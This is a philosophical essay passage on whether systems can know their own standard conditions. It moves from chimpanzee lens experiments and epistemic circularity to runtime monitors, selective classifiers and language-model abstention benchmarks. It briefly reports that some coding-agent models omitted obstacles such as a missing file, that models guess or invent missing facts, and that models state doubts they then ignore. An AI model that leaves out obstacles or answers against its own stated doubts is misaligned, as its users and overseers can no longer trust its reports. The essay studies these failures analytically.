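Having concepts is not the same as knowing that one's judgements are reliable. Nelson follows interpreters of Sellars who think an implicit grasp of the difference between how things are and how they look is enough for such knowledge. In 2016 Carla Krachun and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees grasp this difference, using lenses that made small grapes look large and large ones look small. After seeing what the lenses did, the chimpanzees chose the grape that looked smaller and got the larger one. The researchers also moved the containers out of sight so that the chimpanzees couldn't just track the large grape.

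A final test checked whether the chimpanzees had merely learned to avoid the magnifying lens. A large grape was behind that lens and a medium one behind plain glass, so they had to choose the magnifying lens to pass. All of them passed. Five of seven also passed a test with tinted filters that changed the colour of the food, which is close to John's problem with the lamp. In an earlier study without a demonstration of the lenses, only five of 14 chimpanzees had passed.

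Carruthers could object that the chimpanzees learned about lenses and grapes, not about their own eyesight. John likewise learned from Jim about lamps and ties, so the objection works only if knowing one's standard conditions requires explicit thoughts about one's own perception. Nelson thinks Sellars should not demand that much. The birds and the chimpanzees took different tests, although Nelson mentions that chimpanzees trained to use symbols have also matched relations.

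### What follows for an abstention threshold

A selective classifier easily passes a version of Hampton's test. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was more accurate on the images it accepted than on the full set. Either such a network has metacognition, or better accuracy on chosen tests is not enough to show metacognition.

On Carruthers's account, the tie camera at most estimates risk. Its score of 0.7 concerns whether the tie is blue, and the threshold of 0.8 determines whether it answers or abstains. Carruthers could argue that even a second network that predicts which labels are wrong has only learned which images are risky, just as an animal learns which places are dangerous, rather than anything about the camera.

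On Proust's account, the answer depends on where the score comes from. Abstaining because of how yellow an image is would not be metacognition, since a yellowness detector evaluates the image. SelectiveNet's selection head is a better candidate for metacognition, because it is trained with feedback about the network's own errors and its output controls whether the system answers. Disagreement within an ensemble is also a fact about the system's own processing. A plain softmax score is a borderline case, since the same number is used both to choose the answer and to evaluate it.

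A threshold isn't enough to pass Nelson's test. Suppose the owner shows the camera a few ties both under the lamp and in daylight. To match the chimpanzees, the camera would then have to label other blue ties correctly under the lamp, and still label green ties as green rather than avoid that label altogether. Abstaining prevents some mistakes but doesn't correct for the light. A network that made this correction after a brief demonstration would have a much better claim to an implicit grasp of its standard conditions, even if it never abstained.

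### Who monitors the monitor?

A monitor works only in some conditions, whatever it represents. A second monitor that checked the first would have the same limit, as do the technician's tests of Dretske's instrument. The resulting regress arises each time somebody relies on a monitor, whereas Sellars's regress concerned how anyone could make a first observation.

Adding levels of monitoring doesn't help if they all depend on the same image. Suppose the camera computes a label f(x) from an image x, a first monitor computes m₁(x, f(x)), and a second computes m₂(x, f(x), m₁). All three results depend only on x, so a single, more complicated monitor could compute the final verdict directly from x. The whole stack therefore gives both ties in case (c) the same verdict.

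More monitors can help in other cases if they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of the camera's errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of the errors get past both. If the lamp makes both monitors miss the same errors, 10% still get through.

### Why a source can't certify itself

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. Comparing the copies could reveal a misprint in one of them, but a false story would appear in all of them. Similarly, running the camera repeatedly on one photograph may expose a random fault in the computer but not the effect of the lamp.

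The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a more elaborate example in 2000. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, although she has no evidence that it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full. She also sees the reading itself, so she concludes the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge works. If the gauge is reliable, each step uses a reliable process, and reliabilism seems to imply that she *knows* it works, although she has never checked the tank. Vogel took this as an objection to reliabilism.

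Bayes' theorem shows what is wrong with her evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | gauge works) / P(agreement | gauge is broken)

Roxanne compares the gauge with a belief that she took from the gauge, so the two always agree. The probability of agreement is 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a thousand readings don't change the odds that it is reliable. The shop owner would make the same mistake by testing the camera against its own labels, or by treating its average confidence of 95% as proof that it is right 95% of the time.

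William Alston studied the same problem for whole sources of belief, such as sense perception. People can cite many cases in which they seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, but they rely on perception to know the cup was there. Alston called this kind of reliance *epistemic circularity*. The conclusion that perception is reliable isn't among the premises, and if perception is in fact reliable, people may be justified in believing those premises. But a believer in a crystal ball could use the ball to build an equally good record for it, so this kind of argument doesn't help anyone tell a reliable source from an unreliable one.

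Alston thought some kinds of self-support are worth more than others. For example, people use perception to make predictions and then to check whether they come true. Unlike Roxanne's check, this one could have failed.

### Checks that could fail

The most direct remedy is an independent source, such as a dipstick in Roxanne's tank. Suppose the camera judges 95% of ties correctly when it works, but only 50% when the lamp interferes with it. An assistant who examines ties outdoors judges 90% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the assistant and the camera agree on 86% of ties when the camera works and on 50% when it doesn't. If they agree on nine of ten ties, the odds that the camera works are multiplied by (0.86/0.50)⁹ × (0.14/0.50), or about 37.

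Sources that partly overlap can also check one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose the assistant stays indoors, shares half of the mistakes that the lamp causes, and otherwise does as well as before. The assistant and the camera now agree on 72.5% of ties even when the lamp has disrupted the camera, so the same nine agreements multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Two cameras trained on the same daylight photographs may share nearly all of these mistakes.

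Self-correcting inquiry, as Sellars describes it, relies on such partial checks. If John's own reports were the only evidence that the things in front of him were green, his memory of having said "green" would be no better than Roxanne's record. His memory is a real check because he also has other people's judgements and has seen ties in more than one light. Any of these sources can be wrong, but each can expose mistakes in another.

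A fixed classifier, whose parameters no longer change, can do only a little to check its own reliability without new evidence. It can compare its labels for a photograph and a slightly cropped copy, and if they differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, that rules out some kinds of instability, but lamplight could still have caused the same error in both. New evidence could come from a photograph taken by the window, a light meter reading or an assistant's label. Engineers can program a fixed classifier to request such evidence, but they must decide beforehand what it should request and how the result should affect its answer.

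Self-correction in Sellars's sense also requires the system to change in response to what it finds. A classifier that keeps learning can do this if the corrections come from a source other than its own labels. If it trains on the labels it produces under the lamp, it will probably become more confident that the blue ties are green.

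## Can a system name the condition that has failed?

An engineer can program a camera to request a second photograph whenever its score is low, but the request doesn't identify what was wrong with the first. When John tells a customer, "It looks green, but take it outside and see," he shows three abilities that a threshold lacks. He can *name* the condition that has failed, which is the light. He can *predict* that the tie would show its real colour in daylight. He also knows how to *restore* the right light, by taking the tie outside.

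A system can have one or two of these abilities without having all three: naming a failed condition, restoring it, and predicting what will happen once it is restored. A dashboard light marked "oil" names a problem but doesn't predict how the engine will run after a refill. Automatic headlights restore the light on a dark road without predicting what the driver will then see.

### Conditions that engineers write down

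Makers of automated vehicles list in advance the conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself safely. This set of conditions is called the vehicle's operational design domain. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, write that it includes fixed features such as the type of road, temporary ones such as weather, light and traffic, and moving ones such as pedestrians. If the vehicle meets conditions outside this domain, such as a road without markings, it should refuse to take over the driving or promptly begin a safe fallback.

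A runtime monitor is a program that checks such conditions during use. Suppose the shop owner writes three rules for the camera: the light meter must read between two values, the lens must be clean, and only one tie may be in view. When the lamp goes on, the reading leaves the permitted range and the screen shows "wrong light". This works even in case (c), because the meter's reading doesn't come from the image.

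The monitor represents the light in the sense that requires a system to use the information, because the light reading determines whether the camera answers. It also distinguishes bad light from a dirty lens, which a confidence score can't do. Both points hold even though the owner wrote the rule and the camera didn't learn it. But nothing in the program represents why light matters. If the owner had mistakenly listed the day of the week as a condition, the monitor would apply that rule in the same way. On Sellars's view, the owner, rather than the monitor, still has the knowledge of the standard conditions.

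Such a monitor predicts very little. Its rules imply that the camera may resume classifying once the reading returns to the range, but not which label it would then give. Its fallback also usually avoids the bad conditions instead of restoring good ones, as when a vehicle pulls over in heavy rain.

The list also covers only what somebody thought of. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers mostly use learned components because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. The limits they write for a whole vehicle may not match the data limits that matter to its learned components. For example, the rules might permit driving at dusk even though the network's training data contained few images taken at dusk. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns its rules from data and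 expresses them in readable form. Engineers can inspect the rules before the vehicle goes into use, but the monitor also makes mistakes.

### Recognising conditions in a picture

Many conditions can't be measured with a simple sensor like a light meter. Ünal and colleagues tested whether models that take in both images and text could recognise such conditions in photographs without special training. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 conditions and road features, including types of lane marking, damaged surfaces and hail. Given a plain list of the options, GPT-4o identified the right one in 40% of pictures. The best prompt raised this to 73% by dividing the task among five simulated experts, such as a weather expert and a sign expert, and making each reason step by step. Asking the model to re-examine its first answers gave only 36%.

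Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% with the best prompt. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Ünal and colleagues judged 73% too low for use on board, where a missed condition could let the vehicle drive itself when it shouldn't. False alarms are also dangerous, because they can trigger an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic.

Recognising a condition is also easier than recognising that it has caused an error. A model that outputs "yellowish light" for every evening photograph would do so whether the camera's labels are right, as in case (a), or wrong, as in case (b). To name the condition that has *failed*, the model would have to connect the light with the label.

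### Confidence when most of the frames are missing

In Ortiz's video study, the condition that failed was the amount of evidence. The prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash to abstain if it couldn't see enough to answer. When Ortiz cut the frames from as many as 18 to six, the model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. One question asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With all the frames, the model correctly answered that the brown dog uses its paws, at 1.00 confidence. With six, it chose a wrong answer at 0.70 confidence.

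Ortiz contrasts losing two-thirds of the frames with losing about 3% of the confidence. But confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, which would justify a 3.8-point fall in confidence. The actual fall of 2.8 points is not far from that.

Other results in the study are harder to excuse. Ortiz also measured the probability the model gave to its preferred option. With frames from only the first half of each video, the model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while this probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the probability was 0.872. These differences are uncertain because the test had just 300 questions, but they suggest that the model's confidence barely changed when half of the video was missing.

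The study doesn't show whether Gemini could have named the problem. Ortiz let the model give an answer, a confidence, a yes-or-no flag for abstaining and a range of supporting frames, but not an explanation. A confidence of 0.70 could mean that a crucial moment is missing or that the question is hard to answer even from the full video.

### Splitting a claim into conditions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims in four steps and does produce an explanation.

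1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must all be true, and marks at least one as critical.
2. A second model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it.
3. The system keeps the highest probability of each kind and marks the condition as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence.
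4. If any critical condition is contradicted, the system rejects the claim. If all of them are supported, it accepts the claim. Otherwise it returns "not enough information".

Suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure in children. The evidence supports the condition that blood pressure fell, with probabilities of 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction. The evidence includes little about the patients' ages, so the condition that they were children gets 0.10 for support and 0.05 for contradiction. The system returns "not enough information" and can identify the patients' ages as the missing information. Under its rules, it would accept the claim if given good evidence that the patients were children. The system therefore has a limited ability to predict how new evidence would change its answer, although it doesn't look for that evidence itself.

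A separate confidence score determines whether the system gives a verdict. For each critical condition, the system takes the absolute difference between the two probabilities, then uses the largest difference as its confidence. In the example, the differences are 0.93 and 0.05, so the confidence is 0.93, which comes entirely from the blood pressure evidence. The system can therefore name one condition as the problem while a different condition determines whether it abstains.

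It also often failed to detect missing evidence. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the full system's accuracy was about 40% with each of six language models. A version without the evidence check always answered "not enough information" and scored 100%, so that was the right verdict for every claim in the test. The full system must therefore have accepted or rejected about 60% of the claims without sufficient evidence.

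Splitting the claims didn't improve accuracy either. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the system with GPT-5.2 was right 35% of the time when it split each question and 55% when it checked the question as a whole. These accuracies count every question, so abstention can't explain the difference, although Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that the unsplit version looked safer because it abstained sooner. Their main argument for splitting is that the system otherwise can't identify which part of a claim lacks support.

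### Questions with something missing

A user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram has left out the dog's weight. A good reply would show all three of John's abilities by naming the weight as the missing fact, predicting that a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg, and asking how much the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions. The models should have abstained on more than 35,000 of these, because the questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise or lacked necessary details. Some of the mathematics and science problems appeared in two versions, the original and a copy without the facts that came before the final question.

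Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. They often invented the missing facts, and their final answers were frequently definite even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. An instruction describing when to abstain helped models with and without the extra training. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the rates are out of date.

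*AbstentionBench* measures whether a model declines to answer, not whether it names the missing information. It counts "I don't know" and "How much does she weigh?" equally as abstentions, though only the second names what is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but often fail to abstain. This internal distinction could be a single signal that something is wrong, with no indication of what is missing.

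*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses pairs of school mathematics problems, one complete and one with information missing. The incomplete problems come from QuestBench, a test of whether models can ask the right question. Because the researchers know what is missing, pairs like these can directly test whether a model names the condition that failed. If they removed the price of the apples and the model asks how many apples there are, it has correctly declined to answer but named the wrong condition.

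The same ability matters when models carry out long tasks on their own. In two of the tests that OpenAI reported with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November 2026, the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently identify at least some of the obstacles they had left out.

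### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced a test of whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Vice quotes the firm as defining the test's "hallucination rate" as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

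In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table shows what such rates mean for three other models, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The numbers of wrong and declined answers, and Claude's number of right answers, are calculated from the published scores.

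| Model and reasoning effort | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Claude gave more correct answers than either Gemini model, but also far more wrong ones. "High" was the highest setting available for Argon, so its low rate doesn't come from a reduced setting. Carbon's rate did depend on the setting. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% at medium effort, so more reasoning went with more guessing, as in *AbstentionBench*.

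A low guessing rate doesn't by itself show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 2%, while Artificial Analysis found 50%, so the two companies were evidently measuring different things.

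### Why models guess

Adam Kalai, who helped introduce PQ learning, argued with other colleagues in 2025 that common ways of grading language models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero. A model tuned for high scores will learn to guess.

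The remedy is to penalise errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.8, the penalty is 4 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.5. This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. Artificial Analysis (2025) criticises ordinary grading for the same reason. Its net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%.

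The argument explains why guessing is common, but not why the rates range from 4% to 59%. All these companies compete on many of the same tests, so their training choices must matter too. The argument also means that a high guessing rate is weak evidence of inability, because a model may have a good signal of its own uncertainty and still answer. A penalty for errors could make a model decline more often without improving its ability to name what is missing. To reward that ability, graders would have to check whether a model names the right condition. They would also have to penalise irrelevant warnings, or models could earn credit by attaching a long list of caveats to every answer.

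### Is the stated condition the real reason?

Suppose a language model declines to name a tie's colour and adds that the lighting may be misleading. People often write this about photographs of clothes, so the model may have learned it as a standard excuse. The explanation could be true and still have no effect on the decision to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models wrote down doubts and then answered anyway, which shows that a model's stated doubts don't always determine whether it answers.

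Researchers could test this by keeping the photograph the same and changing only what they tell the model about the lighting. They would also need a neutral statement and a question that lighting doesn't affect, such as whether the tie is striped. The table gives invented abstention rates for three models that all give lighting as the reason when they abstain.

| Question and statement | Lighting affects the decision | Lighting plays no part | Any mention of a lamp causes caution |
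|---|---|---|---|
| Colour; "taken in daylight" | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Colour; "taken on a Tuesday" | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Colour; "taken under a yellow lamp" | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Stripes; "taken under a yellow lamp" | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Only the first model abstains when the lighting makes the specific answer it would give unreliable. The second gives a reason that doesn't affect its behaviour. The third responds to the word "lamp" but doesn't connect the lamp with colour.

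In a harder version, the researchers could test prediction by showing the model the image from case (c), explaining that this lamp makes blue ties look green, and asking what colour the tie would be in daylight. A model that uses the information should answer "green" if told that the photograph was taken in daylight and "blue" if told that it was taken under the lamp. The statement about the lighting would replace the light meter's reading. To test whether the model can also detect the lamp without being told, the researchers would have to omit the statement and change the light in the photograph.

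In another experiment, researchers could edit the model's written reasoning, replacing "the lamp makes this look green" with "the lens is dirty", and let the model continue. If the output then includes a request for a clean lens, the written reason guides the request, but if the request is still for daylight, something else does. Researchers could also alter the internal activations that encode the lighting, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's representation of its answers, and check whether the explanation and the decision change together.

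A stated reason may be useful even if it played no part in the decision. Carruthers and Williams suggest that people, too, may work out afterwards why they skipped a trial. Even if John did this, his customer would still learn the tie's colour by taking it outside. The objection therefore counts strongly against treating a stated condition as evidence of how the system decided, but less against following it as advice.

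The advice is useful if restoring the named condition corrects the error, which the shop owner can check. Suppose the system names the lamp as the cause of 100 wrong labels and a smeared lens as the cause of another 100, and the owner photographs all 200 ties again in daylight without cleaning the lens. If daylight corrects 80 of the labels in the first group and 15 in the second, the system can tell the two causes apart fairly well. If it corrects about half of each group, the named condition doesn't help the owner decide whether to move the tie or clean the lens.
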